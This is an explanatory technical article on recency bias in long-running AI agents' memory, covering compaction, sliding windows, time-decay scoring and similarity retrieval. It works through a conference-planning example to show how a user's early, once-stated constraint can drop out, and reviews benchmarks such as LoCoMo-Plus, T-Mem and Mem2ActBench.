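# Recency bias and lost constraints in the memory of long-running AI agents

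## How an agent carries notes through a long task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a search engine, a file editor or a booking system. A long task can take hundreds of steps and produce more text than the model can read at once. The agent then works partly from a shortened record made up of a summary of its earlier steps, the last few exchanges word for word, and notes fetched from storage. Recency bias means giving newer content more weight than its importance to the task warrants. An agent with this bias may lose requirements that the user stated only once, near the start, and still produce a fluent, well-organized answer.

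An agent might spend 400 steps planning a conference. At step 5, the user tells it that every room must be reachable without stairs. The next 300 steps concern speakers, ticket prices and catering. The agent then assigns the rooms and writes up the plan. The timetable is clear and the budget adds up, but one session is upstairs in a building without an elevator. Some attendees cannot get to that session, so the organizer cannot use the plan.

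The step-free rule is a standing constraint, a requirement that stays in force until someone withdraws it. For 300 steps it is also a dormant constraint, one that has no bearing on what the agent is doing but will apply to a later decision.

### The loop and the window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs. The software around the model combines the user's request with its own instructions into a prompt, the text the model will read. It splits the prompt into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens, which form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. The software carries out any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. When the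 user writes again, the next prompt includes the whole earlier exchange before the new message.

Each request Codex sends to the model is self-contained. If the agent needs to remember something from step 5 at step 400, the surrounding software, or harness, must include it in the text the model reads at step 400. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, separates three things that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how many tokens a model can read at once, and whether information from one step is still available at a later one. A model that can read a huge number of tokens at once can still have no lasting memory, and a harness can get a model with a small capacity through a very long task by summarizing as it goes.

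A model's reading capacity is its context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call to the model. Everything counts toward it, including tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists one million tokens for all recent Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a million tokens is about 2,500 pages of dense text.

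Tool results fill the context window quickly. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes an agent that had to compare eight review documents on aging research, each about 41,000 tokens long. The prompt grew from 1,058 tokens to 166,043 after the agent opened four documents, and to 335,279 by the fifth and last call to the model. File contents made up 96.3% of this text, while the user's instructions, about 357 tokens, made up 0.1%. On a model with a 200,000-token window, the usual size for earlier Claude models, the run would have stopped after the third call with the task unfinished.

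A model can also lose accuracy and recall as the text in its window grows, well before the window is full. Engineers call this context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites reported accuracy losses of 14% to 85% in tests where all the relevant information was still present. Many systems therefore shorten the history long before they have to. The same paper notes that Anthropic recommends doing so at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads.

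### Compaction

Compaction replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. Cim and colleagues put it in one line. Let H be the history, p an instruction to summarize, and τ (tau) a threshold in tokens. Whenever H is longer than τ,

H′ = LLM(H ⊕ p)

where ⊕ joins the two texts end to end. The summary H′ then takes the place of H. In practice there are four steps, and each involves a choice that someone has made in advance.

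Compaction starts when the agent's context reaches a set size. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an automatic version that starts at 150,000 input tokens by default, though developers can set the threshold as low as 50,000. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), starts at 90% of the context window by default. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, generally starts at 75%, according to its own *Compaction* page.

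Next, a model receives the history and a summary prompt. In its default prompt, Anthropic tells the model that the summary will replace the raw history, and asks for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The user's requirements may well count as helpful, but the prompt does not mention them. Developers can use their own prompt instead. The model may not receive the whole history. OpenClaw, for example, caps the input for each summary at 160,000 characters, about 40,000 tokens. When the history is longer, half of that space goes to the newest messages, copied word for word, a quarter to the user's older messages, a tenth to the oldest messages of any kind, and the rest to samples from the middle.

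Models write short summaries even when the history is long. Cim and colleagues had four open-weight models, of 8 to 120 billion parameters, summarize histories of different lengths. The summaries averaged 981 tokens for a 2,048-token history (48%) and 3,015 tokens for a 98,304-token history (3%). Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one made little difference. These models are smaller than those behind the leading agents, so the exact ratios may not apply to those agents.

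Many systems then keep a recent tail, the last few turns word for word, beside the summary. OpenClaw keeps a tail of 20,000 tokens by default when a user starts compaction by hand. In Anthropic's automatic version, the developer has to add the tail by pausing after the summary and putting the recent messages back. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer version in which the application requests the summary, and the developer can keep a tail by having the summary cover only the older turns.

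In the last step, the agent restarts with a prompt that contains the summary, the tail if there is one, and anything new. OpenClaw saves the full transcript on disk, but the model no longer reads it unless something fetches it. Users cannot always check what has survived. OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, sometimes with a few earlier messages, so the conference organizer could not open it to look for the step-free rule.

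In the conference example, suppose each step adds roughly 1,000 tokens, the trigger is 150,000, and the agent restarts each time from a 3,000-token summary and a 20,000-token tail. It compacts near step 150 and again near step 277. By step 150 the rule is 145 steps old and the tail covers only the last 20 steps, so from then on the agent has the rule only if the summary includes it. When the agent turns to the rooms, after step 305, it still has the rule only if both summaries kept it, and both were written during work on speakers, prices and catering. With a trigger of 750,000 tokens the agent would never compact, because the whole history is only 400,000 tokens. The user's sentence would still be there at the end, among a great deal of other text.

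Summarizing is difficult because the agent must write the summary before anyone knows what the later steps will need. Chen, Pan and colleagues describe compaction as predicting what will be relevant without access to the future. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers, warns that aggressive compaction can remove details whose importance shows only later. Experiments confirm that constraints are among the details lost.

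### Vector memory

The other way to carry information forward is to store it outside the context window and fetch it when needed. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 218 papers and describes several kinds of store, including plain text files, database tables, graphs of linked facts, and combinations of these. The most common is the vector database, which represents each note as a list of numbers so that the agent can find notes with similar meanings.

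In many systems, the agent's model decides what to record and saves it with an ordinary tool call. Just before compaction, OpenClaw also reminds the agent to save important notes. The step-free rule gets into the store only if the agent writes it down, either at step 5 or after a reminder like this.

A second, usually much smaller model then computes an embedding of the note, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. The numbers work like coordinates, and texts with similar meanings lie in similar directions. When the agent needs something from the store, the same model embeds the query, which may be the user's latest message or a search phrase the agent has written.

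To compare the two, most systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of the lists' lengths makes the score depend only on direction. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. For text embeddings, a score of 1.0 indicates the same meaning, and a score near 0 indicates almost no shared content.

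Finally, the system fetches the k notes that score highest, a step called top-k retrieval, and adds their original wording to the prompt. If the conference agent has 200 notes and k is 5, the prompt includes only five of them. With large stores, the search is usually approximate, which saves time but can occasionally miss a close match.

Fetching stored notes keeps each note intact, unlike summarizing, but every fetch requires choosing which notes to bring back. Huang and colleagues point out that a poor ranking method returns irrelevant notes, which interfere with the task. Plain cosine similarity ignores a note's age, so it doesn't favor new notes as such. It also ignores importance, and the query usually comes from whatever the agent is working on at that moment.

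### Where the step-free rule can get lost

An agent may use compaction, vector memory or both. Between step 5 and the finished plan there are four places where the rule could have dropped out:

1. In the summary. The model that compacts the history writes about speakers and catering and leaves the rule out.
2. In retrieval. The rule is in the store, but when the agent looks for available rooms, other notes score higher and fill the k places.
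3. In reading. The rule is in the prompt at the moment the agent picks the rooms, and has no effect on the choice.
4. In the final answer. The agent takes the rule into account while it works, and may even list it among the requirements at the top of the plan, but the schedule underneath still has a session upstairs.

The organizer sees the same upstairs session in every case, so they cannot tell from the finished plan alone what went wrong. Researchers therefore measure both retention, which is whether a constraint is still present in the text the agent sees after compaction or retrieval, and compliance, which is whether the agent's answer or action respects it. Losing the rule in the summary or in retrieval is a failure of retention. If the rule was in the prompt and the session is upstairs anyway, only compliance has failed, and a better summary would not have helped. An agent can also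 comply by luck if every available room is on the ground floor, and a test that checks only the outcome would count that as a success.

### Rules that still hold and facts that have changed

For prices, room availability or a speaker's travel dates, the newest statement is often the best guide, so agents should not simply give old content more weight. Suppose the caterer quotes $40 a head at step 60 and raises the price to $46 at step 210. An agent that still budgets with $40 is using a stale memory, a stored fact or rule that has since been changed or withdrawn.

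The age of the step-free rule has almost no bearing on whether it still applies. The user stated it once because once should be enough, and it still holds after 395 steps without another mention. Only a later statement about the same thing would change it. If the user writes at step 250 that the speakers' lounge may be upstairs after all, the agent should follow the newer instruction for the lounge and keep the rule for every other room. So an agent has to know whether anything has replaced the older statement, which it can't learn from a date stamp. A system that always trusts the latest text gets the catering right but may lose the rule about rooms, while one that holds on to its earliest notes may keep the rule and get the catering wrong.

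The claim to test is that the usual methods for managing agent memory favor recent content over standing constraints, producing advice that reads well but cannot be used. The evidence is mixed. Keeping a recent tail of the history and drawing queries from the current step both favor new content, but summarizing does not always do so. Cim and colleagues observe that compaction also shortens the newest part of the history, so an agent has to rediscover what it had just worked out. In some experiments, the old version of a fact also prevails over its correction.

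## Rules that favour the newest content by design

Some systems favour recent content by design. They either delete history beyond a certain point or give each stored note a score that falls over time. These rules take little compute and suit facts that change, but they apply to old statements whether or not those statements are still in force.

### Keeping only the last turns

The simplest method is trimming, which keeps the last N turns and deletes the rest. *Short-Term Memory Management with Sessions* (OpenAI, 2025), a guide that OpenAI has since archived, includes working code that trims the history whenever something new arrives. In this code, a turn is one user message plus everything after it, including tool calls and their results, up to the next user message, and N is 8 by default.

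How long the step-free rule stays in context depends on whether the system limits user turns or tokens. If the organizer states the rule in their first message and the limit is eight user turns, their ninth message pushes the rule out, even if the messages in between were one-line replies. If the organizer writes nothing for 300 steps, those steps all belong to one turn and the rule stays, but so does all the tool output, which may not fit in the context window. A token limit prevents that overflow but drops the rule sooner. At 1,000 tokens a step, a 20,000-token limit has dropped step 5 by step 25.

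OpenAI's guide lists as a drawback of trimming that earlier constraints "can vanish once they scroll past N." It recommends trimming for tasks in which recent steps matter far more than distant ones. The method needs no extra model call, gives the same result every time and leaves recent tool results unchanged.

The guide also describes a version that keeps the most recent steps and replaces everything older with a summary of at most 200 words. This preserves more than deletion does, but it still gives far more space to the newest steps. In the conference example, the first compaction leaves roughly 23 tokens for each older step and 1,000 for each recent one.

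### What a sliding window costs

*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026) compared deletion with summarizing at the same token budget. An agent had 24 turns to complete ten tasks in a simulated project. Some tasks had to follow others, some needed a resource that was busy, and some failed a set number of times before they succeeded. The agent had three tools for looking things up and one for carrying out a task.

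In the sliding-window condition, the software kept the newest turns that fit into a fifth of the full history and dropped the rest. In the summary condition, the budget was the same, but a digest of observed facts replaced the dropped turns. A program extracted the digest by fixed rules, without a model. The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash were:

| Text the agent received | Tasks completed | Tool calls | Look-ups among them |
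|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 80% | 37.4 | 19.0 |
| Sliding window | 72% | 71.4 | 55.1 |
| Digest of facts | 83% | 39.0 | 19.5 |

With the sliding window, the agent made almost twice as many calls, and nearly all the extra ones were look-ups. The completion rates are weaker evidence because each condition had only ten runs and the sliding-window runs came from a different batch. In that batch, the full-history agent completed 83%, and the 11-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). When the window held only a tenth of the history, completion fell significantly, to 66% (p = 0.016).

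Liu then put specific pieces of the dropped history back at the end of the prompt. In this set of runs, the sliding-window agent without these additions completed 66% of the tasks with 72.9 calls. Restoring facts that the agent could have looked up again, such as which tasks depended on which, raised completion to 80% and cut calls to 35.8. Restoring information that existed only in the history, such as constraints revealed by earlier failures, raised completion to 78% but only reduced calls to 69.0.

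A user's standing constraint resembles this history-only information because no tool call will recover it. Its loss is also harder to notice. In Liu's simulation, an agent that breaks a constraint sees the task fail, but the conference agent can book an upstairs room without seeing an error message.

The size of the effect varied. GPT-5.5's calls rose from 39 to 82 with no significant change in completion, while Qwen 3.7 Plus made only 2.9 more look-ups. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where an agent can look around again, the sliding window did not increase look-ups, but the agent completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the window.

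In a 24-turn task whose facts were about equally easy to look up again, Liu's results show that choosing facts by recency worked nearly as well as two other methods. When the digest had room for only some of the facts, filling it with the most recent ones cut look-ups by 20.4% compared with a plain sliding window. A random choice cut them by 22.1%, and a choice based on what the agent had needed later in a reference run cut them by 22.4%.

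### Scores that fall with time

Many vector memories rank notes by time as well as by similarity. The best-known formula comes from *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulated village of characters run by language models. Before a character acts, the software scores all its notes and passes the top ones to the model:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of simulated hours since the character last retrieved the note. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives the note when storing it. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the note and the current situation. The software rescales each of the three scores to run from 0 to 1 across all the notes and weights them equally.

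Suppose the conference agent last retrieved the step-free rule 400 hours ago and stored a note about a speaker's travel two hours ago. With illustrative values for importance and relevance, the scores are:

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total without recency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-free rule | 0.135 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.335 |
| Speaker's travel | 0.990 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.190 |

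The rule and the travel note tie until recency is added, which puts the travel note well ahead. The table uses recency values from before rescaling. Rescaling would widen the gap slightly, because if the rule has gone the longest without retrieval, its recency becomes 0, while the travel note's is about 0.99. Rescaling gives the least recently used note a 0 and the most recently used note a 1, whether they were last used a year apart or an afternoon apart.

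Recency can lower a note's score by at most one point, so a constraint's score can rise again when its subject comes up. If the agent turns to the rooms and the rule's relevance rises to 0.9, the rule's total score becomes 1.935, which is higher than that of the travel note, whose relevance would now be low. A two-hour-old note about room capacity, with importance 0.4 and relevance 0.9, would still score higher than the rule, at 2.29.

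An importance of 0.9 may also be too high. *Generative Agents* uses a prompt that rates memories by how "poignant" they are, with brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a breakup as a 10. That scale suits characters in a village, but a rule about stairs could easily get a low rating.

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, took their formula from the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

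R = e^(−t/S)

R is retention, t is the time since the system last recalled the note, and S is the note's strength. S starts at 1, and each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to zero. If t is in days, a note that the system has never recalled has a retention of 0.0009 after a week. A note with four recalls has a retention of 0.25 a week after the last recall. Zhong and colleagues wanted forgetting to make a companion chatbot seem more natural, and they call the model "exploratory and highly simplified." Neither formula was meant for an agent that must obey an instruction for hundreds of steps.

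Current systems still use versions of both. The survey *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use the three-part score. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, combines similarity, importance and a recency term that halves at a fixed interval. According to *Unified Memory*, a third-party guide, the default weights are 0.5 for similarity, 0.3 for recency and 0.2 for importance, and the half-life is 30 days. The half-life in *Generative Agents* works out to just under six days.

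With CrewAI's defaults, the step-free rule would score about 0.53 and the travel note 0.78. Recency accounts for only 0.10 of that gap, and the rest comes from the rule's low similarity to the current step. Developers can make the preference for recent content much stronger. For a fast-moving project, CrewAI's documentation shows a recency weight of 0.5 and a half-life of seven days, which would give the rule a recency score of 0.19.

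OpenClaw is more cautious and leaves time decay off by default, according to *feat(memory): Add opt-in temporal decay for hybrid search scoring*, the description of a code change. When a user turns it on, dated daily notes lose half their weight every 30 days, but the main memory file and topic files do not decay. The step-free rule would therefore keep its full weight if the agent had written it in the main file, but not if it had written it in a daily note.

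### How disuse lowers a note's score

*Generative Agents* and *MemoryBank* both measure a note's recency from the last time the system retrieved it. This favours notes in regular use over a dormant constraint. While the agent is arranging speakers and catering, the step-free access rule has little relevance, so the agent does not retrieve it. The rule's recency then falls, which makes the agent less likely to retrieve it next time.

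*CAMeR* (2026) tracked this loop in a test with 14 memories over 20 rounds. Memories that the agent retrieved kept weights between 0.92 and 1.0. Those it never retrieved lost 1% of their weight each round and ended at about 0.82. At that rate, they would fall to 0.37 after 100 rounds.

The damage depends on what the system does with a low score. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) uses MemoryBank's formula and deletes any memory whose retention falls below a threshold. Its tests did not simulate the passage of time, so they cannot show how much harm the deletions do. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that aggressive pruning can erase rare but essential knowledge. A constraint that the user stated once fits that description.

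*Oblivion* (Rana, Hung and colleagues, 2026) keeps every memory in storage but lowers the priority of neglected topics. Its formula counts the turns since the agent last used a topic, and a temperature setting controls how fast the topic fades. At temperatures of 1 and 3, retention fell to nearly zero. At 50, memories hardly faded, and the working buffer filled up. A temperature of 10 gave the best balance. Even at that setting, the formula puts retention at only 0.007 after 100 idle turns for a topic with the highest possible usefulness and frequency scores. Rana and colleagues say that the temperature needs tuning for each task, but a developer can't know in advance how long a user's rule will go unused.

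Other systems vary the decay rate by type of memory. In the system described in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026), an ordinary fact moves from the working store to an archive after 46 turns without a retrieval, or after 206 if the system has already retrieved it ten times. Every search still covers the archive. Statements about who the user is never decay, which Edogun and colleagues describe as a policy decision. In *FadeMem* (2026), more important notes fade more slowly. These exceptions would protect the step-free rule only if the system recognized it as a lasting or important fact.

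Importance ratings can fade as well. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026), the importance of an event awaiting long-term storage halves about every 29 days.

### Language models that prefer newer dates

Some systems fetch a broad set of candidates and then ask a language model to put them in order, a step called reranking. This step can favour new content even if nobody has programmed it to. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on 129 search queries. Each model sorted 100 passages per query, then sorted them again with invented publication dates added. The passage in last place got the date January 1, 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier than the one below it, back to 1926 for the top result.

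With the dates added, passages moved by an average of 1.8 to 5.3 places, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one moved 95 places. The top ten results became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, a modest shift given that sorting purely by date would have made them 90 years newer. Some of the shift may be ordinary instability in the ranking, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and any passage that entered from below made the group newer.

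In a second test, which gives clearer evidence, four open-weight models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the model's choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, and asked again. Llama 3 8B reversed 25% of its choices and Qwen2.5 72B reversed 9%. Larger models were generally less affected, so current models, which the study does not cover, may show less of this bias. A system that prints a date beside each note and asks a model to pick the most relevant ones gives the model the same kind of cue. However, the passages in the test were web search results, so the size of the effect on an agent's own notes is unknown.

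### When recency helps

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for time decay. Preferences change, the newer of two conflicting facts is usually correct, and a store that only grows returns more and more irrelevant old material. The guide recommends fast decay for customer service and slow decay for legal and medical facts.

Weighting by recency improved results in tests on changing facts. Removing time weighting from *LiCoMemory* (2025) lowered its scores on questions about updated facts from 80.8 to 51.9 on one measure and from 85.1 to 57.0 on another. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, searched descriptions of software vulnerabilities. Similarity alone never put the newest relevant item in the top ten, and adding a recency term did so for 60% of queries. Results depended heavily on how the recency weight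 was tuned. On a log of 849,579 computer logons, searches using a weight tuned to that log always found the newest item, while searches using the weight tuned on synthetic data never did.

These tests measure whether a system finds the newest version of something, so they cannot show what happens to a rule that has only one version. The benefit is smaller or absent on broader measures. *Caching for the Future* (2026) reports that removing decay changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, although a separate measure of generalization fell from 10.8 to 1.9. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), the agent used a log of earlier successes and failures to decide how to approach new tasks. Discounting old entries at a moderate rate worked better than discounting them faster or not at all.

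Edogun and colleagues tested decay as a ranking signal on questions about ten long synthetic conversations. Adding each fact's decay weight to its search score lowered answer reachability, their measure of retrieval quality, by 5.3 points. They now leave that signal off by default and use decay only to decide which facts stay in the working store.

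## Why similarity search misses a constraint the current request does not resemble

A vector memory can favour recent work even when its scores include no time decay. The agent bases each search query on its current step, so the search returns notes about that step's subject. If the agent started on the subject only recently, most of those notes are new. A rule from the start of the task gets into the prompt only if it resembles the query closely enough.

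### How a search for rooms passes over the rule about stairs

By step 330, the conference agent has 200 notes and has been working on the rooms since step 305. It searches for "rooms free on Saturday morning for 80 people" with k = 5. With invented similarity scores, the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | Note | Saved at step | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rooms free on Saturday, by hour | 322 | 0.84 |
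| 2 | Number of seats in each room | 318 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Hire price of each room | 320 | 0.76 |
| 4 | Projectors and microphones, by room | 326 | 0.73 |
| 5 | Expected attendance at each session | 311 | 0.70 |
| 6 | Saturday lunch for 80 people | 240 | 0.66 |
| 12 | Every room must be reachable without stairs | 5 | 0.55 |

The five notes that reach the prompt all come from the last 20 steps. The step-free rule ranks twelfth because it concerns stairs, while the search concerns times and seats. The agent can therefore choose a room that is available, large enough and affordable, even though it is up a flight of stairs.

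The step numbers have no effect on these scores. The list of seats would still rank second if the agent had saved it at step 8, and the rule would still rank twelfth if the user had stated it in the same words at step 328. The search misses the rule because it ranks notes by similarity. The miss is a sign of recency bias only when the search is about recent work and most of the notes on that work are also recent, as they are here. An agent that returns to a subject it last handled at step 20 will mostly fetch old notes.

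A search for "requirements for the rooms" would probably have found the rule, but the agent would first have had to suspect that a rule existed.

### Fetching more notes

The agent would still miss the rule with k = 10 but would find it with k = 15. The developer usually sets k in advance, without knowing how far down a rule will rank. The rank also gets worse as the store grows. In this example, eleven notes score higher than the rule. If the store doubled with the same mix of subjects, 22 notes would score higher and the rule would drop to 23rd place.

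*Agent Memory as Recommendation* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes a question about a purchase and a competition. The only message with the evidence needed to answer it mentioned neither, and the initial search ranked it 89th. A trained ranker that also used features such as the message's author, age and length moved it up to 14th.

Fetching more notes also adds text the model does not need. Zhang and Sun measured the effect of such text by giving two models every message they needed to answer a question and filling the remaining space with other messages. High-ranking near misses lowered accuracy by 17.7 points for Qwen3-32B and 4.7 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Random filler of the same length lowered Qwen's accuracy by 7.0 points and had no measurable effect on DeepSeek's. A larger k adds mostly near misses, because the extra notes are the next most similar ones.

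*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising k moderately did little harm. On MemoryAgentBench, a set of memory tests from 14 sources, scores with k at 5, 10, 30 or 60 stayed within 1.3 points of the score at 15. At 120, the score fell by 14.57 points. A developer could therefore raise k enough to retrieve a rule ranked twelfth with little effect on the score, but could not keep raising it until every early rule is retrieved.

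### Checking every step against the store

Instead of searching only when it needs something, an agent could compare every new step with all its stored notes and retrieve any that match strongly enough. In *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, Chen and Wang (2026) show that this gets harder as notes accumulate, because it becomes more likely that at least one irrelevant note will score highly by chance. They set a similarity threshold that gave false alarms 5% of the time with eight stored messages. With 2,048 messages, the same threshold gave false alarms 84% to 100% of the time.

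Keeping false alarms constant requires a stricter threshold. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and N is the number of notes, the share p of irrelevant notes that may pass the threshold is

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N) ≈ −ln(1 − α) / N

To keep the chance of at least one false alarm per search at 5%, a similarity threshold can let through only about 1 in 156 irrelevant notes in a store of eight, 1 in 3,900 in a store of 200, and 1 in 40,000 in a store of 2,048.

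A threshold this strict also excludes relevant notes. Suppose the scores of relevant and irrelevant notes follow bell curves of equal width, and relevant notes score two standard deviations higher on average. Chen and Wang's formulas then give about a 30% chance of finding the relevant note in a store of eight notes, 7% in a store of 200 and 2% in a store of 2,048. Chen and Wang prove that no other rule using the same scores can do better when the relevant note is equally likely to be anywhere in the store. Improving the odds requires scores that separate relevant notes from irrelevant ones more clearly.

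Similarity to the current request is a poor signal that a dormant constraint applies. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests whether models bring up a planted constraint when it applies to a later request that looks harmless on its own. Chen and Wang found that similarity thresholds recovered at most 9% of these constraints when false alarms were kept low. *TriggerBench* also reports that models given up to 100,000 tokens of text answered direct questions about earlier content almost perfectly, but became much less able to raise a constraint unprompted.

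### LoCoMo-Plus, a test with dissimilar cues

*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this gap with a benchmark that extends LoCoMo, a widely used set of ten long conversations with questions about them. Each new item has a cue and a trigger. The cue is a two-line exchange in which a speaker reveals a goal, a value, a state of mind or the reason for a change. The trigger is a remark or question from the same speaker at least a week later. In one item, the speaker gives up sugary drinks after a cousin's diabetes diagnosis. Months later, the speaker says they barely recognize the person who used to grab whatever sounded good, and a good reply connects this remark to the earlier decision.

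Language models wrote both the cues and the triggers. Li and colleagues prompted the model to write triggers that people could link to the cue "but similarity-based retrievers cannot", without using the cue's nouns and verbs. They then removed pairs with high similarity according to BM25, which compares words, or MPNet, which compares embeddings. Human reviewers checked that each cue was worth remembering and was needed for a helpful reply to its trigger. The researchers then inserted the pairs into LoCoMo conversations, with other dialogue between each cue and its trigger.

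A language model judges the replies. A reply passes if it acknowledges the cue or adapts to it, and fails if it ignores the cue. The judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.80 and 0.82, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.90. The scores were:

| What the model received | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the top 5 passages, three embedding models | 37.2–45.3% | 12.3–15.6% |
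| GPT-4o with a memory system (Mem0, SeCom or A-Mem) | 57.2–59.6% | 14.9–17.2% |
| GPT-4o with the whole conversation | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the whole conversation | 71.8% | 26.1% |

Retrieval scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only pairs with low similarity. The results show how badly retrieval does on such pairs, but not how common such pairs are in real use. Retrieval is also not the only problem, since the models in the last two rows had the cue in their prompt and still failed about three quarters of the items or more.

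Passing the test is also different from complying with a constraint. A generic reply to the remark about old eating habits would fail the test without breaking any rule. Every item has a relevant cue, so a system that brought up old memories at every opportunity would lose no marks for it. The step-free rule is stricter because ignoring it makes the plan unusable.

### Widening the search

*JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system scored 62.59% on the benchmark's 401 questions, compared with 31.67% for the strongest competing system, 21.70% for the full conversation and 15.71% for plain retrieval. GPT-4.1-mini wrote and judged all the answers.

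JustMem stores a conversation as very short notes, averaging fewer than 20 tokens, each with a link to the original text. When a query arrives, a model plans the search in one of three ways:

- *Lookup* searches with the original query.
- *Compose* adds up to two reworded queries and pools the results.
- *Replay* follows the links from the best notes and adds the original conversation to the prompt.

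In each case, a reranker keeps at most ten of the short notes, so Compose gives it more notes to choose from without making the list longer. On LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, adding the reworded queries raised accuracy from 71.20% to 76.60%.

The conference agent would benefit if one of the reworded queries happened to mention access. But the planning prompt requires the model to keep the original query's subjects and constraints and not to predict the answer, so it is unclear why a rewording would retrieve a rule about stairs. Chen and colleagues did not test JustMem's parts separately on LoCoMo-Plus, so the source of the improvement is unknown. It is also unclear which system was the strongest competitor, because the paper calls it MemOS but gives it the same LoCoMo score as MemoryOS, a different system in the main comparison.

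### Writing down future uses in advance

When *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores a note, a language model also writes short descriptions of situations in which the note could matter, and the system later searches both the note and these descriptions. In the paper's example, a user mentions that a colleague has a serious seafood allergy, and a month later asks where to take the team for dinner. The question does not resemble the note about the allergy, but it does resemble a stored description such as "choosing a restaurant for a team dinner", which leads the system to the note.

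For the step-free rule, the model might write "assigning rooms to sessions" and "choosing a place for the speakers' dinner". The search for free rooms would then match the first description closely. The model has to predict future uses, as it does when it summarizes, but a poor prediction does less damage here because the original note stays in the store.

T-Mem scored 74.81% on LoCoMo-Plus, against 48.63% for HyperMem, the next best system in the comparison. When Guo and colleagues removed the descriptions of future situations, T-Mem's score fell to 62.34%. When they also removed the descriptions of the original scene, it fell to 52.62%. That is still above HyperMem's score, so other parts of the system also help.

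T-Mem used GPT-4o to write its answers. The same model scored 21.1% when given the whole conversation, so it could evidently use many of the cues once the system had picked out a few relevant scenes. *CUE-Mem* (2026), which tests implicit cues in conversations that include images, also concludes that the main difficulty is preserving and finding the evidence. People who read the full histories as text scored about the same on explicit and implicit items (83.2 and 82.8), so the implicit items were not simply too vague to answer.

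T-Mem would probably handle the step-free rule less well than its score suggests. Three of its five authors also worked on LoCoMo-Plus, and the prompt that generates the scene descriptions takes two short turns of dialogue as input, the same format as the benchmark's cues. A separate part of T-Mem writes future uses for single facts, such as an allergy or a rule about stairs. Removing that part and the labels for single facts lowered the score by only 0.25 points, though Guo and colleagues say the benchmark cannot properly measure that part's value. T-Mem needs about 969 model calls and 1.56 million tokens to build the memory for one LoCoMo conversation. T-Mem's score is not directly comparable with JustMem's, because the two papers used different models to write and judge the answers.

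### Finding the missing details for a tool call

In LoCoMo-Plus, a system only has to reply. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mem2ActBench* whether agents can use old information in an action. They wrote 400 requests, such as "book that flight" or "use my previous preference", that leave out details a tool needs but that earlier conversations contain. To check that each request depended on memory, they had a model attempt it without the history and kept only the requests it failed.

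The main measure is F1, which combines the share of the agent's details that are correct with the share of required details it supplies. Without retrieval, F1 was 10.0. The best search method, which combined keywords and embeddings, reached 30.7 with k = 5 and 30.3 with k = 10. Supplying the right memories directly raised F1 to 53.8.

Finding the right memories therefore accounted for about 23 points, and raising k from 5 to 10 recovered none of them. The remaining errors came from using the memories incorrectly. Missing evidence was the most common cause of failure across the memory systems, even the strongest ones, but in those a growing share of failures involved evidence that the agent had fetched and not used. The systems ran on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, so current models may use fetched evidence better.

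These tasks are easier than the conference example in one respect, because the agent can tell that something is missing. The request includes the words "my previous preference", and the tool call has an empty field to fill. In the conference example, the step-free rule leaves no empty field, so nothing prompts the agent to search for it.

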